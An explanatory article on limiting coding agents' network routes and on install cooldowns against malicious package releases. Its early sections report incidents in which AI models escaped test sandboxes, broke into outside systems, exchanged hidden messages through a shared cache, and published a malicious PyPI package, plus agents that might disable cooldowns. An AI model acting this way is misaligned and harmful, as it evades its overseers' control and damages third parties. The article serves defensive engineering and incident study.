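An agent without the team's write token can still write to the code host if an attacker supplies a token for another account, as in the Cowork case. The agent may also post there without an attacker's help. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* mentions a separate OpenAI model that escaped a sandbox and posted to GitHub.

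Registries differ in how easily a domain rule can separate downloads from uploads. npm handles both at registry.npmjs.org, so allowing that domain permits both. PyPI receives uploads at upload.pypi.org, which a team can leave off its allowlist. But GitHub Agentic Workflows automatically includes subdomains, so allowing pypi.org there would also permit uploads unless the workflow's author blocked upload.pypi.org.

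### Ways to narrow a permitted route

Removing a route is safer than filtering it. A team can often remove the route to the registry by downloading everything in the lockfile in a separate step before the agent starts. For the date-library upgrade, that step would also have to select the new version and download any new indirect dependencies. It should not run the packages' install scripts, which can run later inside the sandbox, because a malicious release could otherwise act while the network is still open.

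Fetching packages early suits planned upgrades better than open-ended work, because an agent that discovers halfway through that it needs another package has to stop and request one. Early fetching doesn't make the packages safer, but it does prevent malicious code that later runs in the sandbox from using the registry to send anything out.

Where a route has to stay open, a proxy can restrict the type of request. Each web request includes a method, such as GET to retrieve something or PUT to store it. A registry rule that permits only GET lets npm download packages but not publish them. The proxy has to decrypt the connection to read the method, and this inspection has its own drawbacks and risks. An attacker can still send some data out in the address of a GET request, but would then need a way to see the registry's records of requests.

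Read-only rules don't work for every service. A model request has to send the prompt, and Git uses POST, a method for sending data, both to fetch code and to push it. For these services, the proxy also has to check the URL. A rule for a code host can allow the URL Git uses to fetch one repository and block the URL it uses to push.

When a service must receive data, the proxy can restrict requests to one identity, as Anthropic did for Cowork. The proxy either adds the job's own credential to each request or checks that it is there, and refuses any other credential. This controls which account receives the data but not who can read it there, so an agent with a token that can post public comments could still publish source code.

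### The package cache in OpenAI's July 2026 incident

Many companies run a package cache, an internal server that fetches packages from a public registry and serves them to builds, so that builds don't connect to the registry directly. The cache can also enforce a waiting period for new versions. But it needs its own outside connection, and an agent that takes control of the cache may gain that connection.

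OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that models under test had reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw in its package cache, their only permitted network route. They then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. The test, ExploitGym, measures how well models can exploit software flaws, and OpenAI ran it without the classifiers that normally block dangerous hacking. The models were apparently looking for the test's answers.

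OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model the company never intended to release. Agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers and obtained some private data. OpenAI's customer data and products were unaffected.

The cache also let agents communicate. OpenAI gave many jobs the same credential, which let them store files in the cache. Agents that were supposed to work separately began leaving one another messages, at first without exploiting any flaw. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), thousands of agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages. Each could build on what the others had discovered, so the shared cache weakened the isolation between jobs as well as the boundary with the internet.

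OpenAI had a chance to stop this earlier. It says in its technical report that an internal team saw messages and forbidden internet access in late May. A security alert on 27 June led staff to the agents' activity, but the responders on duty advised that the test didn't need to be stopped. After the agents overloaded the cache in early July, OpenAI removed the shared credential from new jobs, blocked the vulnerable functions and restricted the types of request agents could make. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July, and the next day agents used a different flaw to reach the internet.

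So narrowing access to the cache was sensible but not sufficient. A read-only rule limits what a client can ask a server to do, but a flaw in the server may let the client do more. A team with a package cache needs to patch it as quickly as any internet-facing server and restrict what it can reach.

### What OpenAI changed afterwards

OpenAI's technical controls now prohibit high-risk jobs from reaching the internet, whether directly or through another internal service. For internet content, those jobs may use only a service that supplies stored copies. Other research jobs need case-by-case permission before that service fetches live pages for them. OpenAI is also isolating, restricting or replacing the internal services that agents can still reach.

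Two independent layers enforce the network limits, one at the sandbox and one across the wider computing cluster. This is meant to prevent a compromised sandbox or supporting service from opening a path to the internet by itself. High-risk code must also run in virtual machines.

OpenAI had monitors that read a model's reasoning and actions, but they weren't running on these tests. The company estimates that the current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the models entered Hugging Face's systems. That estimate benefits from hindsight, since OpenAI improved the monitors using what it learned from the incident. For the most severe alerts, staff must now pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

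IANS's *Rogue AI threat* (2026) reports that OpenAI went further in October and will train its most advanced models without live internet access, because of current limits in alignment research, monitoring and the security of internet infrastructure. Few software teams could work entirely offline, but many could fetch what a job needs before it starts.

### What the incident shows about ordinary agents

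OpenAI had asked these models to attack software, with safeguards reduced, and some of the tasks may have been impossible. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages during the break-in. The agents most involved also used unusually large amounts of computation for reasoning. Almost none of these conditions apply when a developer upgrades a date library.

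OpenAI later measured how often a model attacked systems outside its assignment during ExploitGym. With the normal harness and system prompt from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the rate could fall below 1% of the rate with a simpler research prompt. These preliminary experiments covered one kind of test, but they suggest that the model is much less likely to behave this way in Codex than in a bare test environment.

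The first signs came from a training run in early May, not from a hacking test. An agent had a spreadsheet task that depended on online files it couldn't open, and it tried and failed to get out through the package cache. A coding agent is in a similar position whenever a firewall blocks a download that its job needs. OpenAI also describes a model working inside the company that found something it had been using was missing, then explored other running machines without a good reason. OpenAI judged this case low-severity. A coding agent's instructions should therefore tell it to stop and report a blocked connection, and the developer should treat that as an acceptable result.

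However, instructions don't restrain attackers. OpenAI expects other models, including open-source ones, to reach similar capabilities soon, and attackers will be able to use them deliberately. So the low rate in Codex isn't a good reason to leave a cache unpatched.

### Anthropic's test environments that were online by mistake

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). It found a fourth incident in August. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts then found no others of similar severity.

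In these exercises, Claude had to retrieve hidden information from a practice machine. A misconfiguration had left the environment online, although the prompt told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access. Neither Anthropic nor the partner that built the environment knew about the error. Claude could reach the internet without finding a flaw in the sandbox because the route was already open. When Anthropic contacted two of the affected organisations in July, neither had noticed the intrusion.

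One incident shows the danger of allowing access to a registry that accepts uploads. During an exercise, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, apparently to attack a fictional company. Fifteen real systems installed the package in the hour or so before PyPI's automated security removed it. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used credentials leaked from that system to enter the company's database. An allowlist would probably have stopped Claude earlier, because Claude had to use other websites to create a PyPI account. But if an attacker supplied an account in advance, a rule that permitted uploads to PyPI would let the package through.

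At first, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to operational failures than to failures of the model. In its more critical September assessment, it says that Claude interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing and was willing to take harmful actions to finish a task. In a simulation of the PyPI case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so their rate may not predict what they would do on the real internet.

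Anthropic thinks this behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told Claude to carry out a cyberattack and extra safeguards are running. That is reasonable, but the configuration error could happen anywhere. Anthropic believes none of the four incidents would have occurred if the environments had been offline as intended.

### Testing the boundary before the agent starts

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. Anthropic now asks outside testers who use pre-release models with reduced safeguards to verify that configuration before every evaluation. By default, the only outside connection should be to the model's own service, and the keys should stay outside the sandbox. Testers should also have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox and then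 try to escape, under close supervision and without internet access, ideally inside a second sandbox.

Prompts, including those for coding agents, should state limits as instructions rather than as facts. If someone has left a connection open, "You do not have internet access" is false and may lead the model to treat real systems as simulated, while "You should not access the internet" still applies.

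Like the outside partner, Anthropic had misconfigured some of its sandboxes. Its review of recent internal tests found several errors that models had used, although none led to a compromise of outside systems. A team with less security expertise should expect to make similar mistakes.

Testing can reveal an open route or a known weakness, but it can't prove that no others exist. OpenAI had tested and validated its sandbox before the July incident, and the models still found unknown flaws in the package cache. In October, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reported that even after the company strengthened its defences, its testing agents found ways out of hardened virtual machines and new paths to the internet. Teams need to repeat tests when the software, the rules or the model changes.

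Before the date-library job, a short script can test the network restrictions from inside the sandbox. It should confirm that the agent can reach its model and any other service the job needs. Then it should try to reach an unlisted site, connect directly without the proxy, look up an unlisted domain name, and upload harmless data to a permitted service using a test account that doesn't belong to the job. The agent shouldn't start if any of these last four attempts succeeds.

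## How install cooldowns work

An install cooldown is meant to block malicious releases that network rules allow because they come from a permitted registry. If a publisher released a version at time *t* and the cooldown is *d*, a tool may adopt that version at time *n* only if *n* − *t* ≥ *d*.

The tool relies on researchers, automated scanners and less cautious users to find a harmful release during the wait, because it doesn't examine the code itself. A cooldown therefore works only if it lasts longer than the exposure window, the time between a malicious release's publication and its removal or public exposure. For popular packages, the window is usually hours long, according to GitHub's *The case for a cooldown*.

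### Four releases and a seven-day wait

Suppose the agent upgrades the date library at noon on 20 November with a seven-day cooldown. The manifest accepts any version from 2.4.0 up to but not including 3.0.0, and the registry lists four versions.

| Version | Published | Age at noon on 20 November | Eligible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4.0 | 2 October, noon | 49 days | Yes |
| 2.4.1 | 10 November, noon | 10 days | Yes |
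| 2.5.0 | 15 November, noon | 5 days | From noon on 22 November |
| 2.5.1 | 20 November, 9 a.m. | 3 hours | From 9 a.m. on 27 November |

The installer discards the two versions that are too new and takes the newest of the rest, 2.4.1. Without a cooldown, it would have taken 2.5.1. If 2.5.1 is malicious and the registry removes it that afternoon, it never becomes old enough to install.

The rule would also make the installer choose 2.5.0 from 22 to 27 November, even if the publisher had released 2.5.1 to fix a serious bug in it. Developers of the package manager for the Dart programming language have discussed skipping any version that was soon followed by another.

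A cooldown takes effect when a tool chooses versions, which happens when someone adds a package, upgrades one or regenerates the lockfile. If an existing lockfile records version 2.4.0, an ordinary install fetches 2.4.0 regardless of the cooldown.

Tools differ in how they handle a lockfile in which a colleague without a cooldown has already recorded 2.5.1. Bundler, the Ruby installer, accepts it because locked versions bypass the check. pnpm used to accept it too, but since version 11.1.3 (*npm pnpm 11.1.3*) it checks every lockfile entry before downloading anything and stops if one is too new. Checking the lockfile is better for a pipeline that receives agents' pull requests, since an agent may have written the lockfile on a machine with weaker rules. A team can turn off pnpm's check to save memory, but pnpm's *Dependency Resolution Settings* advises against that if outside collaborators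 can edit the lockfile.

The same test has to apply to indirect dependencies. Version 2.4.1 might need a package of time-zone data and accept any recent version of it. If the cooldown covered only packages the project names itself, the installer could combine a ten-day-old date library with a time-zone package published an hour ago. pnpm and npm apply their cooldowns to the whole dependency tree.

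If no acceptable version is old enough, npm stops with an error. pnpm also fails the install if the team set the cooldown, although in an interactive terminal it first offers to exempt the new versions. If only pnpm's built-in one-day default applies, pnpm installs the new version anyway, adds it to the project's list of exemptions and prints a message. With the default, an agent that asks for exactly 2.5.1 would therefore get it on the day of release. A team that runs agents should set the cooldown explicitly, even if it only wants one day.

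### Which clock and which date

A cooldown can block versions newer than a minimum age or versions published after a fixed date. With a minimum age, new versions become eligible over time without anyone changing the settings. A fixed date keeps the eligible versions the same whenever the install runs, as long as they are still on the registry. This helps to reproduce an old build, but the project gets no updates until somebody changes the date. npm supports both, with `min-release-age` for a minimum age and the older `before` for a fixed date.

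A rolling cutoff can move during a long job, so that one step rejects a version and a later step accepts it. *Protect Against Supply-Chain Attacks with Release-Age Cooldown* describes how Fromager, a Python build tool, avoids this by fixing the cutoff when each run starts. pnpm can use one reference time for several runs, but it rejects a time more than ten minutes in the future, presumably because that would make new releases look old. Astral's Python installer, uv, converts the cooldown period into a timestamp and stores it in the lockfile. According to Astral, the timestamp stays the same until someone has uv choose versions again, for example by upgrading.

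The calculation also needs a reliable publication time. A Python release can contain several files, and its publisher can add more later. uv therefore checks when each file was uploaded to the registry, so the cooldown still applies to a new file in an old release.

A package cache has its own dates, which can be misleading. AWS's *Gating packages on version age* warns that the `publishedTime` field in CodeArtifact, Amazon's package cache, sometimes holds the time when CodeArtifact last updated its record rather than the original publication time, and the response doesn't indicate which. A check based on that field could reject a version that has been public for years. CodeArtifact keeps the original dates, but in a different place for each type of package.

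Code from Git may have more than one plausible date. For GitHub Actions, which are reusable pipeline steps, Dependabot starts the cooldown from the date of the underlying commit. If a maintainer releases a 100-day-old commit today, it passes a seven-day cooldown immediately, even if nobody outside the project has used it.

Some private registries don't supply publication dates. uv treats a file without a date as unavailable, while pnpm by default skips the cooldown check for a package without one. pnpm's default breaks fewer installs, but it can leave a team believing it has a cooldown when pnpm isn't enforcing one. Setting `minimumReleaseAgeIgnoreMissingTime` to false makes pnpm refuse packages without dates.

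Which tools got cooldowns first depended largely on whether their registries already listed publication times. If they did, the installer only had to filter the list. npm's registry has listed these times for years, and PyPI added upload times in 2022. The compact index that Ruby installers use has none, so Bundler has to request them from another address. Cargo, Rust's package manager, faced the same obstacle. AWS notes that the index Cargo normally reads from CodeArtifact also lacks dates, so a team has to check them in a separate step. Even on npm, the dates appear only in a package's full record, which can run to several megabytes, while installers normally request a much shorter one.

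### Exemptions and security fixes

A company usually wants its own libraries as soon as it publishes them, so most tools allow exemptions. In npm, the pattern `@myorg/*` exempts every package under the company's name but not the packages they depend on. The exemption doesn't control where a package comes from, so a stranger who registered the same name on the public registry could publish packages that skip the wait. npm therefore advises companies to own that name on the public registry.

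Narrower exemptions are safer. pnpm can exempt a single version of a package instead of all future versions, and can delete exemptions that the lockfile no longer needs. uv and Bundler can set a different cooldown for each registry, so a private registry can have no cooldown while the public one keeps a seven-day cooldown. Cargo's design has no exemption list. A developer who needs a new version requests it by its exact number, and the lockfile records that choice.

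A cooldown can also delay security fixes, because a fix is a new release too. Dependabot applies its cooldown only to version updates, which keep packages current. It immediately opens pull requests for security updates, which replace versions with known vulnerabilities. When Dependabot prepares a security update, it also sets the project's pnpm or Yarn cooldown to zero so that the installer doesn't block the fix.

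npm does the opposite. If the cooldown stops `npm audit fix` from installing a repaired version, npm keeps the vulnerable one, warns the user and exits with an error. The user then has to exempt the package or shorten the wait. Hex, the package manager for the Elixir language, lifts the cooldown automatically if the locked version has a security advisory. Developers disagree about how freely fixes should skip the wait, since an exemption for urgent releases is also useful to an attacker.

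### Versions and defaults

Cooldowns are now common, but many are off until someone sets them. The table gives the position in late 2026.

| Tool | Setting and unit | Available since | Default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependabot | `cooldown`, days | July 2025 | 3 days for version updates |
| Renovate | `minimumReleaseAge`, a period | 2019, under another name | Off, but 3 days for npm packages in its "best practices" configuration |
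| npm | `min-release-age`, days | 11.10.0, February 2026 | Off |
| pnpm | `minimumReleaseAge`, minutes | 10.16, September 2025 | 1 day since version 11 |
| Yarn | `npmMinimalAgeGate`, minutes or a period | 4.10.0, September 2025 | 1 day for new projects since 4.15 |
| uv | `exclude-newer`, a period or date | Periods since 0.9.17, December 2025 | Off |
| pip | `--uploaded-prior-to`, a period or date | Dates since 26.0, periods since 26.1 | Off |
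| Bundler | `cooldown`, days | 4.0.13, June 2026 | Off |
| Cargo | `min-publish-age`, a period | Experimental since August 2026 | Off |

The differences in units make mistakes easy. A value of 7 means seven days in npm but seven minutes in pnpm. Misspelling a setting's name can be worse, because the tool may ignore the setting. Until version 12, pnpm ignored unrecognised settings without warning, so a team that mistyped the name had no cooldown of its own. In *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026), one popular repository's configuration used `default: 4` instead of `default-days: 4`, so Dependabot did not apply the four-day wait.

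An installer's reported settings don't always show whether a cooldown is active. *ARTIFACTORY*, a support article from the package-cache maker JFrog, notes that npm can report `min-release-age` as unset when it is active, because npm converts the value into a date internally. A more reliable test is to request a harmless package version released today and confirm that the installer blocks it.

### Update bots

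An update bot such as Dependabot or Renovate opens pull requests to adopt new versions, and its cooldown delays those pull requests. Renovate can instead open the pull request at once and mark it with a pending check until the version is old enough. One bot can cover many languages. Go and Composer, the PHP package manager, still have no cooldown in their installers, so their users depend on a bot for the delay.

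Dependabot's three-day default doesn't apply to commands that other people or programs run. In the date-library job, the developer gives the upgrade to an agent, which runs the install command itself, so the agent could install a release that is ten minutes old.

A bot's cooldown can also miss indirect dependencies in the bot's own updates. Classmethod's *pnpm v11 minimumReleaseAge Causes Dependabot CI Failures* describes one such case. Dependabot proposed an update to a direct dependency, and regenerating the lockfile selected the latest version of an indirect dependency, caniuse-lite, which was only a few hours old. The project's pipeline used pnpm 11, which checked the lockfile and refused to install that version. The failure was a nuisance for the developers, but pnpm had blocked a version that the bot's cooldown was supposed to hold back.

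Renovate deals with this for npm by giving the installer a cutoff date when it generates the lockfile. If the project has its own cooldown, Renovate uses the stricter of the two. Renovate's *minimum release age* still recommends setting the rule in the package manager as well, since Renovate doesn't yet pass its cutoff to every package manager.

### Installers

A cooldown set in the installer applies when an agent runs an install command, as long as the sandbox has a recent version of the installer and the right settings. A container image with a version of npm older than 11.10, for example, doesn't support the cooldown. A setting in the project's files is copied with the repository, while a setting on the machine also covers projects that don't have one. A team needs the machine setting if its agents work on unfamiliar repositories.

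Each installer enforces only its own cooldown. If an agent working on a JavaScript project runs pip to get a small Python tool, npm's cooldown doesn't apply. It is also easy to forget to set a cooldown for tools that an agent downloads to run once. pipx's *Dependency cooldown* shows how pipx, which installs and runs Python programs, can pass one waiting period to both pip and uv, including for programs it runs without installing permanently.

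Cooldowns can also miss packages from outside the registry. For example, uv's cooldown doesn't cover code that a project takes directly from a Git repository. npm 12 reduces this exposure by refusing Git dependencies and packages from arbitrary web addresses unless the user allows them (GitHub, *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation*, 2026). By default, pnpm lets a project specify such sources directly but blocks its indirect dependencies from using most of them.

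The agent can also turn the cooldown off. uv and Bundler both document a command-line option for this, and an agent that can edit the project can usually edit its settings. Even without an attacker, an overeager agent may turn the cooldown off when the developer asks for a version released yesterday.

The error messages may make this more likely. When npm's cooldown blocks a package, the message gives the cutoff date but also suggests that the requested version doesn't exist. uv's message doesn't mention the cutoff, because uv treats newer files as if they weren't there. An agent that has just read the release notes for 2.5.1 knows that version exists, and might conclude that the registry is faulty and look for the package elsewhere. The agent's instructions should therefore state the waiting period and require the agent to report a blocked version, as it would a blocked connection.

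### Package caches and pipeline checks

A package cache on a separate server can enforce a cooldown that the agent can't change. If the cache hides or refuses new versions, every installer that uses it gets the same delay, whatever the installer's version or settings. Egress control must also block the public registry, or the agent could bypass the cache. For example, users of Gem.coop, a community-run server for Ruby packages, can add a word to the server's address to receive only packages that are at least 48 hours old.

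Installs can still fail when the cache and the installer allow different versions. If the cache lists a new version but blocks its download, an installer without a cooldown will select that version and fail. Two seven-day cooldowns can also conflict if they round times differently. Making the installer's cooldown a day longer than the cache's avoids most of these failures.

CodeArtifact supplies the dates but leaves the check to the customer. AWS's example for npm adds it to the pipeline.

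1. npm works out which versions it would use and writes them to a lockfile, without installing anything.
2. A script reads the lockfile and asks CodeArtifact when each version first appeared on the public registry.
3. If any version is less than 72 hours old, the script stops the build and lists the offending packages.
4. Otherwise, npm installs exactly the versions in the lockfile.

The check runs before any package code does and includes indirect dependencies. But the example allows versions with missing dates, so a team that copies it should decide whether to block them instead.

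A pipeline check protects the build machine, but by then the agent's machine has already run the new library. To prevent that first install, the agent's own installer or the cache it downloads from needs to enforce a cooldown.

### From build stability to a security default

The first cooldowns were meant mainly to prevent broken builds rather than to stop attackers. Tanaka and colleagues trace the idea to Renovate, which introduced a setting named `stabilityDays` in 2019. npm lets publishers withdraw a package within 72 hours of release, so if a project adopted a version immediately, its build could break when that version disappeared. Yarn's documentation still gives this as a second reason to wait.

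Security became the main reason for cooldowns in 2025. Dependabot added an optional cooldown in July, and the JavaScript tools pnpm, Yarn and Bun followed in September and October. pnpm introduced its setting in response to several successful attacks on popular packages. uv, pip and npm added rolling cooldown periods over the following months. pnpm later made a one-day cooldown the default in version 11, and Yarn announced a default one for new projects on 19 May 2026.

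On 14 July, Dependabot began to wait three days before proposing a new version, unless a project chose another period or opted out. The change covers every type of package that Dependabot supports on github.com, according to GitHub's *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown* (2026). GitHub wanted a wait long enough for registries to remove most malicious versions of popular packages, but no longer than necessary, and it wanted to match other tools that wait three days. Opinions on the right period still vary widely. Snyk, a security company whose service also proposes upgrades automatically, waits 21 days and doesn't let users change the period.

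Few projects used a cooldown before GitHub changed the default. Among the 10,000 most popular repositories on GitHub, Tanaka and colleagues identified 1,462 that were active and had a working Dependabot configuration. Of these, 135 (about 9%) adopted a cooldown between July 2025 and April 2026. Adoption rose fastest in March and April. Attackers published malicious versions of axios, a popular JavaScript package, on 31 March, which may have prompted some projects to adopt a cooldown, but the study didn't test this.

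No project that adopted a cooldown had abandoned it altogether by the end of the study. The maintainers of Homebrew, a package manager for macOS and Linux, removed the cooldown from three repositories while they investigated why Dependabot had stopped opening pull requests, and later restored it.

Dependabot allows separate delays for major, minor and patch releases, but each appeared in fewer than one in ten configurations. Of the 244 configurations that set a general delay, 64.3% chose seven days. Tanaka and colleagues caution that this doesn't show that seven days is the best choice.

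Many maintainers may have chosen seven days to satisfy a linter (a program that checks files for known mistakes), without estimating how long a malicious release is likely to last. Of the 92 projects with a known motive, 83 mentioned security. Security was the only motive for 75 of them, and 43 of those 75 were responding to a linter. This was often zizmor, whose default minimum delay is seven days. Datadog's *dependabot cooldown* describes a rule with the same minimum, although its stated purpose is to reduce the number of automated pull requests. Every project in the study that later lengthened its general delay went from three or four days to seven.

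Adopters also tended to be larger projects, with a median of 360 contributors compared with 179 for the rest, and they received nearly three times as many Dependabot pull requests. The July default probably matters most to smaller projects, whose maintainers have less time to look for the setting. These projects now get a three-day delay on Dependabot's version updates without doing anything, although a linter with a seven-day minimum may still flag their configuration.

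## How often a waiting period keeps malicious releases out

A cooldown of length *d* keeps out a malicious release if the release's exposure window, *T*, is shorter than *d*. The share of real attacks it blocks is therefore the share with *T* below *d*.

A cooldown also gives some protection against a malicious release that outlasts it. If the release stays online for *T* days, an installer with a *d*-day cooldown can pick it up only during the last *T* − *d* days. For a release that stays up for ten days, a seven-day cooldown leaves three dangerous days, which cuts the risk to a single install at a random moment by 70%. If the release stays up for two years, the same cooldown cuts that risk by only about 1%.

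This model assumes that *T* stays the same when more people wait. If early users' complaints expose most malicious releases, *T* would grow as more of those users waited. The model also assumes that exposure leads to removal. An installer's cooldown checks only a version's age, so it will eventually accept a package that researchers have exposed but the registry has left up.

### Ten attacks and 21 incidents

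William Woodruff argued for cooldowns in November 2025, as Nesbitt (2026) recounts in *package managers need to cool down*. Of the ten attacks Woodruff examined, eight had windows of less than a week, and a 14-day wait would have stopped all but one. The blogger insanitybit (2025) quotes these results in *on dependency cooldowns*, along with Woodruff's description of the sample as very small. Even if the ten attacks had been a random sample, the true share with windows of less than a week could plausibly be anywhere from about 49% to 94%.

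The ten attacks are well-known cases, not a random sample, so they don't justify telling a team that a week's wait will block 80% of the malicious releases it might encounter. They do reasonably support Woodruff's claim, quoted in *We should all be using dependency cooldowns* (Willison, 2025), that cooldowns stop most highly visible attacks with mass impact, but not all attackers.

GitHub relies on a larger review to support Dependabot's three-day default. The review covered 21 incidents between 2018 and 2026, and GitHub concludes that a cooldown could have filtered out most of the short-lived malicious releases. GitHub names four packages whose malicious versions disappeared within hours, but doesn't say what share of the 21 incidents a three-day wait would have stopped. The review included only widely reported incidents, so it has the same bias towards famous attacks as Woodruff's list.

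The 21 cases in the review are a small part of the problem, and almost all other malicious packages attract far less attention. In the year ending May 2026, GitHub published more than 6,500 advisories (public security notices) about npm malware in its advisory database, or about 18 a day, up from roughly 6,200 the year before. These totals can't be used to estimate what a cooldown would block, because they don't show how long each package was available.

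### How long the best-documented attacks lasted

In September 2025, an attacker phished one npm maintainer and published malicious versions of chalk, debug and around a dozen other packages, which together had more than two billion downloads a week. The code replaced cryptocurrency wallet addresses in the browser. Krebs on Security (2025) cites a researcher who thought countless websites had escaped harm because the response took only hours.

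A malicious release can do serious damage in a few hours. In August 2025, attackers took over Nx, a development toolkit. According to Schneider's *Dependency cooldowns*, thousands of developers lost credentials, including SSH keys and GitHub tokens. The malware also tried to use AI command-line tools on victims' machines to look for information.

Attackers took over axios on 31 March 2026 through its lead maintainer's account. Google, which attributes the attack to a North Korean group, helped affected customers in at least 15 industries and 13 countries. Attackers also compromised LiteLLM, a Python library that connects programs to AI models, in March and October 2026. StepSecurity's *Top CI/CD Security Incidents* gives a timeline of the October compromise.

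| Packages | Malicious versions published | Time until removal | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| ua-parser-js, Ledger Connect Kit, Solana web3.js | 2021 to 2024 | Hours | GitHub |
| Nx | August 2025 | 4 to 5 hours | Schneider |
| chalk, debug and others | September 2025 | About 2 hours | GitHub |
| axios | 31 March 2026 | Under 3 hours | Google |
| LiteLLM 1.107.0 | 21 October 2026 | At most 1 hour 40 minutes | StepSecurity |

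The LiteLLM figure is measured from when the attacker's files were built, so the version was probably on PyPI for less time. A one-day cooldown would have kept out every release in the table. Datadog's *The case for dependency cooldowns in a post-axios world* (2026) calculates that 12 hours would have been enough for axios and Nx, but it calls that an aggressive lower bound and says the usual recommendation is a week.

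Datadog found that half of the organisations it studied had used at least one dependency within a day of its release. Agents can install new releases this quickly without anyone noticing. GitGuardian's *Supply chain attacks every other morning* describes an agent that decided to update the lockfile of an experimental project during a LiteLLM compromise. The update downloaded the malicious release and ran it. The company wasn't monitoring the project, and staff discovered the infection only because of an unusual load on the system. A cooldown in the installer would probably have made the agent choose an older version.

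### A count of 41 malicious releases

The most careful measurement is in *A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026), which reconstructs 12 attacks between 2018 and 2026, 10 on npm and 2 on PyPI. An attack qualified if an advisory or a published investigation listed the malicious versions and attributed the attack to stolen credentials. Santos-Grueiro included only one or two packages from each campaign that hit many. The resulting sample has 41 malicious releases of 15 packages.

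Half of these releases were online for 3.1 hours or less, and the longest known time was 2.5 days. One release has no known removal time. For 20 of the others, the time is an upper bound. If they were removed sooner, cooldowns were slightly more effective than these figures show.

Santos-Grueiro also examined 4,229 malicious versions in GitHub's npm advisories from April 2023 to September 2026. For 76% of them, an advisory appeared within a day of the version's publication, and for 83% within a week. Advisories often come after the registry has removed a release, so these percentages probably understate how many releases a cooldown would have kept out.

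This larger count covers a much wider range of packages, 1,654 in all, but they come from only 33 separate incidents. A worm can infect hundreds of packages in a day or two, and once researchers recognise it, they can find the remaining infected versions together. A few large campaigns can therefore move the percentages considerably. The count also includes only established packages, with at least three apparently clean versions published a month or more before the attack, so it leaves out packages that attackers created for the attack.

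### One, three or seven days

The two datasets lead to similar conclusions about how long to wait. The table is for a strict cooldown, which never installs a version still in its waiting period, even when no older version fits.

| Cooldown | Share of the 41 releases kept out | Attacks blocked completely, of 12 | Share of the 4,229 versions with an advisory by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 36 (88%) | 10 | 76% |
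| 3 days | 40 (98%) | 11 | Between 76% and 83% |
| 7 days | 40 (98%) | 11 | 83% |
| 30 days | 40 (98%) | 11 | 90% |

Most of the benefit comes from the first day of waiting. A three-day wait would have kept out four more of the 41 releases than a one-day wait, all from attacks on two JavaScript tools, eslint-config-prettier and @rspack/core. Extending the wait from three days to seven would have kept out no more of the 41, and it raises the share of the 4,229 versions kept out by at most seven percentage points.

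Two of the ten attacks Woodruff listed lasted more than a week, which supports a longer wait. The results probably differ because the two lists were chosen differently. Santos-Grueiro counted only releases that attackers published with stolen credentials, while Woodruff's list was broader and included an attack that used a container image. The samples are also so small that one or two unusual cases change the result noticeably.

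For a team that mainly upgrades popular packages, three days is a reasonable minimum. A week allows for a slow response, but the timings provide little evidence that it would stop many more attacks. These figures don't measure how much a cooldown reduces a particular team's chance of infection, because that also depends on which packages the team uses and how often it updates them.

### What famous attacks can't show

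Popular packages have more users and more researchers watching them. A malicious version of axios can cause visible trouble on thousands of machines within minutes, while a malicious version of a package with fifty users might cause none that anyone reports. Famous attacks therefore tend to have a short *T*, and a list of them will make cooldowns look more effective than they are for obscure packages.

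Undiscovered malware creates a larger gap. Every timing in these studies comes from a release that somebody eventually found. A malicious release that is still hidden has no recorded *T*, however long it has been online, so the percentages describe only known malicious releases.

A cooldown protects well when an agent upgrades a popular library that an attacker took over that morning, but much less when the agent adds an unfamiliar package that has been malicious since its first version two years ago. This difference matters for coding agents because, as Singla and colleagues found, they often add packages as well as upgrade them.

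### Valid provenance and self-spreading malware in 2026

Registries have also tried to make stolen credentials less useful. With trusted publishing, a registry accepts releases from a project's registered pipeline, so maintainers don't have to keep a long-lived password or token for uploading. Releases can also carry provenance, a signed record of which pipeline built them and from which repository, and an installer can treat missing provenance as a warning sign.

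But an attacker who controls the pipeline can produce valid provenance records. Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026) describes a case in August in which all ten malicious versions of a package carried valid provenance. In September, Mascellino reported another compromised npm package with valid provenance in *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (2026). Santos-Grueiro counts 119 malicious versions that attackers published through projects' own trusted publishers.

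Provenance can show that a release came from the usual pipeline, but not that its code is safe. A cooldown ignores provenance, so it delays a malicious release from that pipeline like any other. How the attacker got in doesn't determine how quickly someone notices the malicious code. GitHub lists compromised build systems among the attacks that waiting does little to stop, which is right if the attacker hides a subtle change and leaves it alone, but too broad as a general rule.

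Provenance checks and cooldowns can each catch malicious releases that the other misses. pnpm has an optional setting that rejects a version with weaker publication evidence than an earlier one. In Santos-Grueiro's reconstruction, it flagged only 17 of the 41 malicious releases, but those included all five that a one-day cooldown might have let through. Together, the two controls would have stopped all 41. However, the attackers could have got 15 of the 17 past the check by adding publication evidence. The setting also blocks legitimate software. With it on, pnpm 10 couldn't install the latest version of 1.6% of popular packages and 7.6% of recently updated ones.

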